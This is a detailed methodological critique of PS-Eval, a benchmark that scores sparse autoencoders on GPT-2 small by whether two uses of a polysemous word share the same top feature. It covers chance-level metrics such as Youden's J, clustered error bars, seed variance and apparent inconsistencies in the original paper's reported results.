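The top-feature rule makes sense only if activations are on the same scale across features. In PS-Eval's SAEs, every feature direction has length one, so a feature's activation equals the length of the vector it adds to the reconstruction. For an SAE whose directions differ in length, the experimenter should multiply each activation by the length of its feature's direction before ranking the features.

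PS-Eval's default ReLU SAE has an average of 531 active features on a token, so the rule keeps only the strongest feature and discards about 530 others, along with all the strengths. This can cause two kinds of error. Suppose feature A has a strength of 5.1 and feature B 5.0 in one sentence, and the values are swapped in another. The rule classifies the pair as different, though the two patterns are almost the same. Now suppose a feature for the word "space" has a strength of 9 in both sentences, while a feature for astronomy has a strength of 6 in one and a feature for gaps has a strength of 6 in the other. The rule classifies the pair as the same, though the SAE has separated the senses.

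The top feature may also represent something other than meaning. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest using the whole distribution of features instead. They examined features with the logit lens, which multiplies a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find which next tokens the feature makes more likely. Their examples show how this problem can happen, though the results for "space" are encouraging. The top feature for the astronaut sentence makes "flight" and "gravity" more likely, and the top feature for the teeth sentence makes "Layout" and "occupied" more likely.

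The results for "ball" in EN_648 are much less convincing. The top feature for the pool ball favours "handler" and "player", which at least suggest sport. The top feature for the dance favours tokens including "oons", "istics", "antine" and "park". Minegishi and colleagues cite "park" as a sign of the social gathering, but all four look like endings of longer words: balloons, ballistics, Ballantine, ballpark. This feature seems to treat "ball" as the beginning of another word and has no visible connection to dancing. PS-Eval still counts the pair as a success because the two top features differ.

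### Features that are active almost everywhere

Some SAE features are active on a large share of all tokens. If one of them were usually the strongest, it would decide most pairs by itself. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied dense features, meaning those active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed the directions of these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left, almost no dense features appeared. Removing the same number of ordinary features did not have this effect. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model, and changing how the SAE is trained may not get rid of them.

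Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, but several of the kinds they identified would interfere with a word-sense test:

- Some track how far a token is from the start of a sentence, paragraph or text. PS-Eval's template puts every target word second in its sentence, so a feature for sentence position would tend to match in both halves of a pair.
- Some respond to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs as a group. These would also match, since nearly all pairs use the word as the same part of speech.
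- Some seem to follow the current topic, and what they stand for changes from text to text. One opposed pair of features distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. These could differ between two sentences that use a word in the same sense.

GPT-2 small has dense features as well. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found three in SAEs for layer 8: one that grows stronger later in the text (active on about 40% of tokens), one that is stronger near the beginning (35%) and one for repetition (20%). Ait Hou and Hwa found a feature at the same layer that is active on 47.5% of inputs. For 232 of their 407 words, it is sense-blind, responding about equally to the word in either of two meanings. They think it encodes word form, but a feature active on "foot", "church" and "dance" can't identify any of those words. It looks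 more like one of the general signals that Sun and colleagues describe.

None of this shows that the rule usually picks dense features, because a feature can be active often without being strong. Gao and colleagues suspect that TopK often cuts off the two position features when their values are low. If so, these features are often too weak to be among the *k* largest, let alone the largest. Ait Hou and Hwa don't report how often their feature ranks first.

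An experimenter can settle the question for a particular SAE by counting how often each feature is the top feature across all 1,112 pairs. A feature that ranks first for dozens of unrelated words is not tracking the sense of any of them. The experimenter can then exclude every feature that is active on more than 10% of ordinary text, choose the top feature from the rest, and count how many pairs change from a match to a mismatch or the reverse.

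## Scoring the pairs and knowing the level of chance

Every pair now has a human label and a result from the SAE: the two top features either match or they don't. Counting the pairs in each combination gives a two-by-two table. Minegishi and colleagues name the cells as in a medical test, with "same" as the positive result:

| | Same-meaning pairs | Different-meaning pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same top feature** | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
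| **Different top features** | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

"Positive" doesn't mean good here. An SAE whose features follow word meaning has many true positives and many true negatives.

Suppose the top features match in 500 of the 556 same-meaning pairs and in 350 of the 556 different-meaning pairs. Then TP = 500, FN = 56, FP = 350 and TN = 206. The last column below gives the expected score of a rule that ignores meaning and classifies each pair as "same" with probability *q*.

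| Measure | Formula | Example | Rule blind to meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 0.90 | *q* |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 0.37 | 1 − *q* |
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy | (TP + TN) / all pairs | 0.63 | 0.5 |
| F1 | 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision) | 0.71 | *q* / (*q* + 0.5) |
| Youden's J | recall + specificity − 1 | 0.27 | 0 |

Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs that the SAE gets right, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs that it gets right. Among pairs whose top features match, precision is the share that people labelled "same". F1 is a kind of average of recall and precision that stays low if either of them is low.

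W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for judging diagnostic tests. Here, top features match in 90% of the same-meaning pairs and 63% of the different-meaning pairs, so J is the difference, 27 percentage points. The recall of 0.90 alone overstates how well the features separate senses, because top features also match in most of the different-meaning pairs.

### What a rule blind to meaning scores

The blind rule calls the same share *q* of both kinds of pair "same", so its recall is *q* and its specificity is 1 − *q*. These always add up to 1, which makes J zero. Because PS-Eval has equal numbers of the two kinds, accuracy is the average of recall and specificity, or 0.5. Half of the pairs that the rule calls "same" really are, so precision is 0.5 too. Putting these values into the formula for F1 gives

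$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times q \times 0.5}{q + 0.5} = \frac{q}{q + 0.5}$$

van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues (2022), in *The Dutch Draw*, derive the same results for any mix of labels. They propose that every two-way classifier should at least beat the best rule of this kind. On balanced data, the best blind rule for F1 is to call every pair "same", which scores 0.667.

An SAE behaves like that rule if one feature is the strongest on every word. The example's F1 of 0.71 is therefore only 0.04 above what a useless SAE can reach. One of the JumpReLU SAEs that Minegishi and colleagues trained scores almost the same as that rule, with a recall of 0.995, a precision of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.667.

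F1 can also rank two SAEs in the wrong order. An SAE with a recall of 0.50 and a specificity of 0.90 has a J of 0.40, above the example's 0.27, but its F1 of 0.625 is lower than that of an SAE in which the same single feature always comes first.

F1 ignores true negatives, so it depends on which label counts as positive. If "different" were the positive label, the example's F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.50. Minegishi and colleagues also list this second version and the average of the two, which is 0.61 in the example. The average is safer because a blind rule's expected score is at most 0.5. In their longer list of measures, "sensitivity" means the share of pairs with different top features that people labelled "different". The word normally means recall, as it does elsewhere in the same paper.

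Specificity fails in the opposite way, because an SAE that never repeats a top feature scores a perfect 1. Minegishi and colleagues warn about this and recommend reading all the measures together. They suggest accuracy or F1 as safer choices for anyone who wants a single number, which is good advice for accuracy but not for F1.

On balanced data, J carries the same information as accuracy, because

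$$J = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1$$

Accuracy and J stop being equivalent once an experimenter removes more pairs of one kind than the other, for instance because a word is several tokens in another model or because a label is doubtful. Suppose the experimenter removes 156 different-meaning pairs, leaving 956 pairs, of which 556 are same-meaning. Calling every pair "same" then gives an accuracy of 556/956, or 0.58, while J is still 0. J is therefore the better measure to report for any selection of pairs, together with recall and specificity so that readers can see how the SAE did on each kind of pair.

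"Blind" here means only that the results are unrelated to the labels. An SAE whose top features follow the topic of the sentence isn't blind, and its J will be above zero even if no feature represents a word sense. A J clearly below zero usually means that the code has reversed the labels, since PS-Eval stores "same" as 1 and "different" as 0.

### Random features and random SAEs

Minegishi and colleagues calculate the probability of a match if an SAE's top feature were chosen at random from its 24,576 features. They take this probability to be 1 divided by the number of ways to choose two features, about 302 million, which gives 3.3 × 10⁻⁹.

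This step is wrong, because those 302 million combinations all consist of two *different* features and none of them is a match. Whatever the top feature is in the first sentence, a random draw for the second sentence has one chance in 24,576 of picking it again:

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{24{,}576} \approx 4.1 \times 10^{-5}$$

The corrected probability is about 12,000 times larger but still tiny, giving an expected 0.045 matches in all 1,112 pairs. Recall is therefore practically 0, specificity practically 1 and accuracy 0.5, so their conclusion stands. Their precision of 0.5 is a little misleading, however, because about 96% of the time such an SAE would produce no matches, and precision would be undefined (zero divided by zero).

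Uniform random draws are also a poor model of a real SAE, because some features are the top feature far more often than others. If feature $i$ is the top feature in a share $p_i$ of the sentences, two unrelated sentences match with probability $\sum_i p_i^2$. A single feature that is on top in half of all sentences makes this probability at least one in four. The chance level for J is zero either way, but the chance levels for recall, specificity and F1 change a great deal. The plots in PS-Eval's appendix mark "the chance rate" with one dashed line, which makes sense for accuracy and precision. For the other three measures, the right level depends on how often the SAE being tested gives a match.

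An experimenter can find the level of chance by keeping the SAE's results fixed, randomly reassigning the 1,112 labels and recomputing every score. In the example, 850 of the 1,112 pairs match, or 76%. After the labels are shuffled, recall averages 0.76, specificity 0.24 and F1 0.60. The real values were 0.90, 0.37 and 0.71, so the SAE beats random guessing with the same number of matches on all three scores.

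An SAE can beat a blind rule even if training it achieved nothing, because an encoder with random weights also tends to give similar activations the same top feature. If GPT-2's activations for a word are more alike when the word's meaning is the same, a random encoder will have a J above zero, and that separation will come from GPT-2.

The restricted SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues, which keep the encoder or the feature directions frozen at random values, would be a better control. They scored 0.73 on causal editing, compared with 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. Causal editing tests whether changing an SAE's features changes a chosen fact in the model's output. Running the word pairs through a restricted SAE would show how much of a score comes from training. If the restricted SAE had a J of 0.20, training would account for only 0.07 of a trained SAE's 0.27.

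### How precise the score is

A different set of words would give a slightly different score. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a sample from a large imaginary pool of similar items. For scores of 0 or 1 with an average of $\bar{s}$ over *n* independent items, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1 - \bar{s})}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. At chance, with $\bar{s} = 0.5$ and *n* = 1,112, the standard error is 0.015. An SAE that ignores meaning would thus have an accuracy between about 0.47 and 0.53 in 95% of such samples. For J the range is twice as wide, from −0.06 to 0.06.

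The example's accuracy of 0.63 is far outside this range. Its own 95% interval runs from 0.61 to 0.66. For J, it is better to combine the uncertainty in recall and specificity directly:

$$SE_J = \sqrt{\frac{\text{recall}(1-\text{recall})}{556} + \frac{\text{specificity}(1-\text{specificity})}{556}}$$

This gives 0.024, and an interval for J from 0.22 to 0.32. Doubling the interval for accuracy would make the interval for J somewhat too wide, because that calculation doesn't account for the dataset having exactly 556 pairs of each kind.

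These formulas assume that the pairs are independent, but they aren't, because many pairs share a target word. The first hundred rows of the released data, *Wic data for SAE Eval*, contain only 74 target words, and 16 of those words account for 42 of the rows. Later rows probably repeat many of the same words. In WiC's training set, which PS-Eval evidently draws on, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados count 1,256 words in 5,428 pairs, or about 4.3 pairs per word.

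If the SAE has one feature for the word "life" and that feature always comes first, all six of the "life" rows are wrong together. They provide little more evidence than one row would. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) measures this loss with a quantity called the design effect:

$$DE = 1 + (\bar{m} - 1) \times ICC$$

Here $\bar{m}$ is the average number of items in a group, and *ICC* is the correlation between the scores of items in the same group. With 4.3 pairs per word and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.66. The 1,112 pairs would then give as much information as about 670 independent pairs, and the range around chance would widen to roughly 0.46 to 0.54. The correlation of 0.2 is only an illustration, since the true value depends on the SAE. The formula also gives too low a design effect when a few words have many pairs and most have one, as in PS-Eval.

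Miller gives a version of the standard error that needs no assumed correlation. Write $d_i$ for the score of pair *i* minus the average score. For PS-Eval, the formula then comes to

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{w}\Big(\sum_{i \in w} d_i\Big)^2}$$

The inner sum adds $d_i$ over all the pairs for one word *w*, and the outer sum runs over the words. If the pairs for a word tend to be right or wrong together, their values tend to have the same sign, so the word's total is large and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the simple one. PS-Eval has fewer items per group, so a factor that large is unlikely.

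Repeated words can also narrow the interval for accuracy. An SAE with one feature for "life" gets every same-meaning pair for that word right and every different-meaning pair wrong. When a word has both kinds of pair, the errors and successes partly cancel in the word's total. Repeated words therefore widen the intervals for recall and specificity more reliably than those for accuracy or J.

**Resampling by word.** The simplest way to handle all this is a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples from the data itself. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluation results, draws whole groups instead of single items. For PS-Eval, the steps are:

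1. List the distinct target words.
2. Draw the same number of words from the list at random, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some words come up twice and others not at all.
3. Collect all the pairs for each word drawn, counting them twice if the word came up twice.
4. Compute recall, specificity and J on this new set.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the values.

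Repeated sentences need no separate treatment. In the rows on the dataset's page, a repeated sentence always has the same target word, so its pairs stay together. The new sets will not have exactly equal numbers of the two labels, which is another reason to compute J from recall and specificity each time rather than from accuracy.

This works well with hundreds of words but not with a handful. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites earlier findings that the grouped bootstrap and grouped standard error both underestimate uncertainty when there are few groups. A test on CoarseWSD-20 has thousands of sentences but only 20 words, so the same procedure would make its result look more certain than it is. The same applies to a separate score on PS-Eval's verbs if only a few verbs supply most of the pairs.

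Intervals of this kind don't account for wrong labels. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong in each half of the data, and the errors are unrelated to the SAE, the measured J is (1 − 2*e*) times the true J. With 10% wrong labels, a perfect SAE would have a measured J of 0.80, and a measured J of 0.27 would correspond to a true J of about 0.34. This correction is rough because doubtful labels, like the one on the "torrent" row, aren't random and mainly lower the scores of SAEs that follow ordinary meaning.

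### Comparing two SAEs

Many questions in this literature concern which of two SAEs is better. Suppose SAE A gets 706 of the 1,112 pairs right and SAE B gets 740, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. Treating the two scores as unrelated gives a standard error for the difference of

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2} \approx 0.020$$

The 95% interval then runs from −0.9 to 7.0 points, so the difference could be luck.

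But both SAEs saw the same pairs, and some pairs are easy or hard for almost any SAE. Miller recommends subtracting the two scores pair by pair and calculating the standard error from those differences. Where both SAEs are right or both are wrong, the difference is zero. Only the pairs on which they disagree count. If *b* pairs are right only for A and *c* only for B, the standard error is approximately

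$$SE_{\text{paired}} \approx \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b - c)^2}{n}}$$

The result depends on how often the two SAEs disagree:

| Right only for A | Right only for B | Difference (points) | 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84 | 3.1 | 1.0 to 5.1 |
| 183 | 217 | 3.1 | −0.5 to 6.6 |

In the first row, the SAEs rarely disagree, and B is right in most of the cases where they do. In the second, they disagree on more than a third of the pairs, and a lead of 34 could easily be due to chance. Readers can't tell these cases apart from two published accuracies, so anyone who releases a PS-Eval score should also release the result for each pair.

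Repeated words also matter when comparing two SAEs, so the resampling should again be by word, with the same draw used for both SAEs and the difference in J recorded each time. Even large tests need this care. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge test with 12,032 questions, with their neighbours in the ranking. After allowing for groups of related questions, five or six of the nine comparisons stayed unresolved in almost every resample.

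PS-Eval compares SAEs at five expansion ratios, which allows ten pairwise comparisons. If none of the SAEs differed, a 5% threshold would still produce at least one "significant" difference in one of every few such studies. *evalci* offers Holm's correction, which sorts the ten p-values and requires the smallest to be below 0.05/10, the next below 0.05/9, and so on, stopping at the first that fails.

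*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an alternative that fits all the scores at once, with one term for each model and one for each group of items. In PS-Eval, there would be one term for each SAE and one for each word. This method assumes that the correlation between pairs that share a word is the same for every word. Comparing the results with those from Miller's formula is a practical way to check whether that assumption matters.

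### Comparing two ways of training an SAE

A paired comparison can show that one TopK SAE does worse than one ReLU SAE, but not that TopK training gives worse SAEs. Training starts from random weights, so a second run would produce a different SAE.

The differences between runs can be large. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of a feature in the other SAE. Two SAEs for Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features, and two for the larger Llama 3 8B shared 30%. With nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight. ReLU SAEs were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

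Two SAEs could use different features to separate the senses of "space" and still get similar scores. The top feature may also be more stable than most. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found that stable features account for most of the reconstruction of activations, whereas unstable ones have little effect individually and respond mainly to rare surface forms. A top feature contributes the most to the reconstruction at its token, so it is less likely to be one of these weak features. Rare senses are a greater concern because Paulo and Belrose found that the features active least often were also the least likely to recur. A rare sense might therefore get its own feature in one training run but not in another.

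*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* tested four versions of one SAE design that differed in a single setting, with three training seeds for each. On nine of the 34 measures it examined, a different version scored best with each seed. Only seven measures separated the four versions better than chance, and four of those measured reconstruction. Some measures also changed when the test was rerun on an unchanged SAE. PS-Eval was not among the 34, but it avoids this last source of noise because it always gives the same score for a given SAE and a fixed set of pairs.

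Minegishi and colleagues trained three seeds for their comparison of activation functions and show the spread as error bars. Three seeds are much better than one, but they give only a rough idea of the spread. The 95% interval for the average of three seeds extends about 2.5 standard deviations to each side. If accuracy varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.01, the interval would be ±0.025, almost as wide as the one from sampling the pairs. With five seeds, it would be about ±0.012.

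To compare ReLU with TopK, an experimenter can train five SAEs of each kind with different seeds, compute J for all ten on the same pairs, and compare the two sets of values with an ordinary t-test. Reporting all ten values also lets readers see whether the worst ReLU SAE still scores higher than the best TopK one. Resampling the words can't replace the extra seeds, because every resample uses the same trained SAE. Resampling the seeds doesn't help much either, because three or five are too few for a bootstrap.

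## What the published PS-Eval results show

Minegishi and colleagues conclude from PS-Eval that larger SAEs separate word senses better, up to a point; that ReLU beats JumpReLU and TopK; that deeper layers of GPT-2 separate senses better than early ones; and that attention helps to separate them. The conclusion about size holds up fairly well. The other three rest on F1 or on specificity alone, and look much weaker when recall and specificity are combined into J.

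The paper doesn't report J, but on balanced data the precision *P* and recall *R* determine it:

$$\text{specificity} = 1 - \frac{R(1-P)}{P} \qquad\qquad J = R\left(2 - \frac{1}{P}\right)$$

For SAEs with only a published accuracy, J is twice the accuracy minus 1.

### The default SAE and its training text

The default SAE is for layer 4 of GPT-2 small and uses ReLU, an expansion ratio of 32, and a sparsity weight λ of 0.05. Minegishi and colleagues train it on the text of WiC, which is less conventional. They don't mention setting the test sentences aside, so the training text probably includes all of them.

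WiC is also very small for training an SAE. Its 7,466 pairs contain at most 14,932 sentences, or roughly 150,000 tokens at ten tokens per sentence. Training lasts 200,000 steps with a batch size of 8,192. If the batch size counts activations, as is usual, the SAE processes about 1.6 billion activations and goes over each token about 11,000 times. *PolySAE* (2026), which proposes a new kind of decoder, used 300 million tokens of web text to train its GPT-2 small SAEs.

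An SAE with 24,576 features trained on only about 150,000 tokens could learn features for particular words in particular sentences. Training doesn't use the labels, so the SAE can't learn the answers directly. But sentence-specific features would differ between almost any two sentences, which would raise specificity and lower recall.

Minegishi and colleagues also trained SAEs on RedPajama, a collection of general text like that used to train language models. At expansion ratios of 32, 64 and 128, these SAEs had higher recall and lower precision than the ones trained on WiC. We would expect this pattern if the WiC-trained SAEs had memorised some sentences, or if training on text full of ambiguous words had produced finer sense distinctions. The paper shows these results only in a chart, so the difference in J is unclear.

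The best evidence against serious memorisation comes from an SAE for GPT-2 small that Joseph Bloom released for general use. Its accuracy on PS-Eval is 0.66, compared with 0.67 for the best WiC-trained SAE at the same layer. If memorising the test sentences gave a large advantage, the gap should be wider.

### Larger SAEs

Minegishi and colleagues varied the number of features at two layers:

| Expansion ratio | Features | Accuracy, layer 4 | J, layer 4 | Accuracy, layer 6 | J, layer 6 |
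|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6,144 | 0.6005 | 0.20 | 0.4982 | 0.00 |
| 16 | 12,288 | 0.6328 | 0.27 | 0.6203 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 24,576 | 0.6585 | 0.32 | 0.6370 | 0.27 |
| 64 | 49,152 | 0.6669 | 0.33 | 0.6550 | 0.31 |
| 128 | 98,304 | 0.6576 | 0.32 | 0.6686 | 0.34 |

Accuracy rises with size at both layers. At layer 4, it rises by 6.6 percentage points, or about 74 pairs, from ratio 8 to ratio 64. The 95% interval for this gain is about 3 to 11 points, even if we treat the two scores as unrelated.

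The evidence that accuracy levels off around a ratio of 64, and that there is therefore a best size, is much weaker. At layer 4, the SAE with ratio 128 gets about ten fewer pairs right than the one with ratio 64, which could easily be luck. At layer 6, it gets about 15 more right. These results fit steadily shrinking gains just as well as they fit an optimum. The largest SAE also has almost two features for every three tokens of its training text, so any levelling off might have more to do with WiC than with SAEs in general.

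The smallest SAE at layer 6 performs exactly at chance, which is odd because an SAE of the same size at layer 4 reaches 0.60 and one twice as large at layer 6 reaches 0.62. A failed training run would explain this, and repeating the run with another seed would show whether that was the cause.

None of these SAEs comes close to the 80% that people averaged on WiC. The best, at 67%, is roughly level with the BERT model of Liu and colleagues, which got 65% of WiC's pairs right with the target word hidden. The scores aren't directly comparable, because that model had trained on labelled pairs and the SAEs had not. Still, 67% is low enough that sensitivity to the topic of the sentence might account for all of it.

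Only one of the ten published accuracies is possible for a single SAE tested on 1,112 pairs. An SAE gets a whole number of pairs right, so its accuracy must be a whole number divided by 1,112, and only 0.4982 (554 pairs) fits. Four of the ten would fit if each value were an average over three seeds. Minegishi and colleagues may have averaged over batches of unequal size, or used a slightly different set of pairs from the one they released. Neither would change the trend, but a replication is unlikely to match these figures to the last digit.

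### Training without a sparsity penalty

Setting λ to zero removes the pressure to keep most features inactive. Minegishi and colleagues compared an SAE trained at λ = 0 with one trained at λ = 0.1, twice their default. The sparse SAE had higher accuracy, precision, recall and F1, with the largest gain in recall. This control is more informative than one using randomly drawn features, because the two SAEs differ only in the sparsity penalty. The result suggests that sparsity makes the same feature more likely to be the most active when a word has the same sense in two contexts.

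All four measures also improved with Ghost Grads, an extra term in the training loss that trains dead features (those that have stopped activating) to reconstruct what the active features miss. Minegishi and colleagues used it by default, so their scores apply to SAEs with few dead features. An SAE trained without it might score worse even with the same expansion ratio and λ.

### ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK

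The paper's most quoted result is that ReLU has the highest F1 of the activation functions, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK. Minegishi and colleagues conclude from it that SAEs designed for a better trade-off between reconstruction error and sparsity don't necessarily represent meaning better. The JumpReLU SAEs in the table below use a straight-through estimator (STE), a technique that lets training adjust the threshold. The number in brackets is the threshold's starting value.

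| SAE | F1, layer 4 | Recall, layer 4 | Specificity, layer 4 | J, layer 4 | J, layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.90 | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| JumpReLU-STE (0.001) | 0.667 | 0.995 | 0.005 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| JumpReLU-STE (0.0001) | 0.659 | 0.98 | 0.01 | −0.01 | impossible |
| TopK, *k* = 384 | 0.655 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| TopK, *k* = 96 | 0.649 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
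| TopK, *k* = 192 | 0.617 | 0.75 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

The rows are ordered by F1 at layer 4, which puts the JumpReLU SAE with a starting threshold of 0.001 second. Its top features match in 99.5% of both same-sense and different-sense pairs, so it does no better than a rule that calls every pair "same". TopK with *k* = 384 has a slightly lower F1 and so ranks below it, even though it separates the senses fairly well (J = 0.35).

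Two very different SAEs could produce the JumpReLU result. The same feature might be the strongest on nearly every word, or each word might have its own feature that is the strongest for all of that word's senses. PS-Eval can't distinguish these cases because the two sentences in a pair always share a word, but counting the distinct top features across words would.

TopK's good result at layer 4 doesn't carry over to layer 6, where the SAE with *k* = 384 has a J of only 0.05. The layer 4 result is the only one clearly above chance among the six TopK SAEs in the table. Minegishi and colleagues say that the trends at layer 6 are much the same as at layer 4, and ReLU does lead at both. But TopK and JumpReLU change order, even by F1, the measure they use. At layer 6, the published F1 is 0.632 for TopK with *k* = 192 and 0.620 for the better JumpReLU SAE.

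The PS-Eval paper also reports that a smaller *k* gives higher recall and presents this as a benefit of sparsity. As *k* decreases at layer 4, recall rises from 0.62 to 0.75 to 0.88, but specificity falls from 0.73 to 0.31 to 0.20. The top features match more often with a smaller *k*, whether or not the word has the same meaning in both contexts.

ReLU SAEs clearly beat TopK SAEs at layer 6, but at layer 4 the result depends on which of the paper's numbers are right. The default ReLU SAE has a published recall of 0.9034 and a precision of 0.6593, which imply an accuracy of 0.72 and a J of 0.44. For a ReLU SAE with the same layer and expansion ratio, Minegishi and colleagues also report an accuracy of 0.6585, which gives a J of 0.32. ReLU is 0.09 ahead of the best TopK SAE if the higher J is right, and 0.03 behind if the lower one is.

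The lower value of J seems more likely. A recall of 0.9034 and an accuracy of 0.6585 imply a precision of 0.61 and an F1 of 0.73, almost the same as Bloom's SAE (0.60 and 0.73). The published precision is also suspiciously close to the published accuracy, so someone may have entered the accuracy in place of the precision and then calculated F1 from it. But that doesn't explain layer 6, where the two figures are 0.6729 and 0.6370 and still imply different values of J.

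There are other errors in these tables:

- At layer 6, the JumpReLU SAE with a starting threshold of 0.0001 has a recall of 0.8615 and a precision of 0.4599. On 556 pairs of each kind, this would require false positives in 101% of the different-meaning pairs.
- Four of the six F1 values at layer 6 don't follow from the stated precision and recall. For ReLU, the published F1 is 0.751 and the calculated one is 0.735. Averaging over seeds can't explain this, because an average of F1 scores is never higher than the F1 of the average precision and recall.
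- At layer 4, the F1 for TopK with *k* = 96 matches the precision listed for layer 6 (0.5136), so the two layers' precisions may have changed places. In that case its J at layer 4 is 0.05 instead of 0.08.
- An appendix caption states that JumpReLU outperforms ReLU and TopK on F1, precision and recall. The main text and the tables contradict it on F1 and precision. The text around the figure describes a comparison of expansion ratios, so the caption probably belongs to something else.

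The claim that ReLU is the best of the three at layer 6 still holds, because its lead there is so large. Neither layer's J supports the claim that JumpReLU is better than TopK.

### How sparse these SAEs are

The SAEs in this comparison are much less sparse than most. The ReLU SAE has an L0 of 531, the JumpReLU SAEs range from 729 to 831, and the TopK SAE with *k* = 192 has an L0 of 190. Some of the JumpReLU SAEs activate more features on a typical token than the 768 numbers they reconstruct, so they hardly perform a sparse decomposition.

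The JumpReLU SAEs' failure on PS-Eval may reflect their training setup more than JumpReLU itself. Their L0, the number of active features, is around 200 to 300 higher than the ReLU SAE's. A threshold can only switch features off, so for the same weights JumpReLU can't have a higher L0 than ReLU. The higher L0 therefore means that training pushed these SAEs much less towards sparsity.

Researchers now train much sparser SAEs on the same model, GPT-2 small. *PolySAE* uses 64 active features out of 16,384, at layer 8. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), a comparison of methods for finding consistent features, trains SAEs at L0 values of about 32, 64 and 128. Its sparsest ReLU SAE has an L0 of 31, about one seventeenth of the ReLU value in PS-Eval, and still explains 87% of the variance in the activations. TopK explains 89% at almost the same L0, so researchers could compare activation functions at equal sparsity,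 which PS-Eval does not do.

The outcome of such a comparison is uncertain. *Beyond SAEs* reports 161 duplicated features in the sparsest ReLU SAE and 27 in the TopK one. If two features are near copies, a slightly different context can change which one ranks first, and PS-Eval then records a mismatch. Duplicates would therefore reduce recall more for the ReLU SAE than for the TopK one.

*The Price of Amortized inference in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that more sparsity typically worsens several faults, including feature splitting, where several narrow features divide up one broad one. Splitting should lower recall on word pairs, but in PS-Eval recall rises as *k* falls. Some other effect must be stronger there. Perhaps a few general features rank first more often when fewer others are active.

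### Deeper layers

Minegishi and colleagues trained an SAE on each of GPT-2 small's twelve layers and found that specificity increases from about layer 6 onwards. They conclude that the model separates the senses of a word gradually across layers. Reconstruction error and L0 get worse over the same layers, and they argue that judging the deeper SAEs by these standard measures would have been misleading.

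But specificity also rises when top features match less often in both kinds of pair. An SAE that reconstructs its input badly might well have less consistent top features, so the increase in error could be causing the increase in specificity.

The published results cover two layers, 4 and 6, and suggest a trade-off between specificity and recall. From layer 4 to layer 6, the ReLU SAE's specificity rises from 0.53 to 0.61, but its recall falls from 0.90 to 0.81, so J drops slightly, from 0.44 to 0.42. Layer 4 has higher accuracy at four of the five expansion ratios, including the default (0.6585 against 0.6370), and layer 6 has higher accuracy only at 128. Most of these gaps are small enough to be noise, so layer 4 isn't clearly better.

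Results from two of twelve layers aren't enough to refute a claim about depth, especially when the reported improvement only begins at layer 6. Independent evidence also supports part of the claim. Scott and colleagues measured larger distances between unrelated senses in the middle layers of GPT-2 small than in the early ones, and Ait Hou and Hwa found that word form contributes less to the overlap between neurons in deeper layers. GPT-2 probably separates senses better in its middle layers than in its first few, but specificity can't show whether the top SAE feature reflects this. The paper's appendix plots recall and specificity for every layer, so plotting J against depth would need no new experiments.

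### Attention

The argument about attention has the same weakness. At layer 4, the SAE for the attention output had much higher specificity than those for the residual stream and the MLP output, but a lower F1. Minegishi and colleagues take the specificity as evidence that attention distinguishes word senses. The slides for their conference presentation, *Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, repeat the claims about depth and attention, and specificity is the only metric they define.

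A rule that ignores meaning can produce this pattern by calling fewer pairs "same". When the share of pairs it calls "same" drops from 90% to 30%, its specificity rises from 0.10 to 0.70 and its F1 falls from 0.64 to 0.38, while J stays at zero.

Another reason to expect fewer matches from attention is that its output lacks the target word's input vector. In the residual stream, that vector is the same for both sentences, which makes the same feature more likely to rank first. Without it, two different sentences would often have different top features even if the word meant the same in both.

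The claim about attention must be true in one sense, since information about astronauts or teeth can reach the word "space" only through attention. To test which layers carry this information, an experimenter could run the model on the sentence about teeth, replace one layer's attention output at the second "space" with the output from the astronaut sentence, and check whether the top feature in a later residual-stream SAE changes to the one for outer space. Repeating this for each layer, with same-meaning pairs as a control, would show where the model separates the two senses.

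### What the top features predict

PS-Eval only checks whether two top features are the same, so Minegishi and colleagues used the logit lens to look at what some of them represent. With $W_U$ for GPT-2's output matrix, the scores it gives to the possible next tokens are:

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,(f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i)$$

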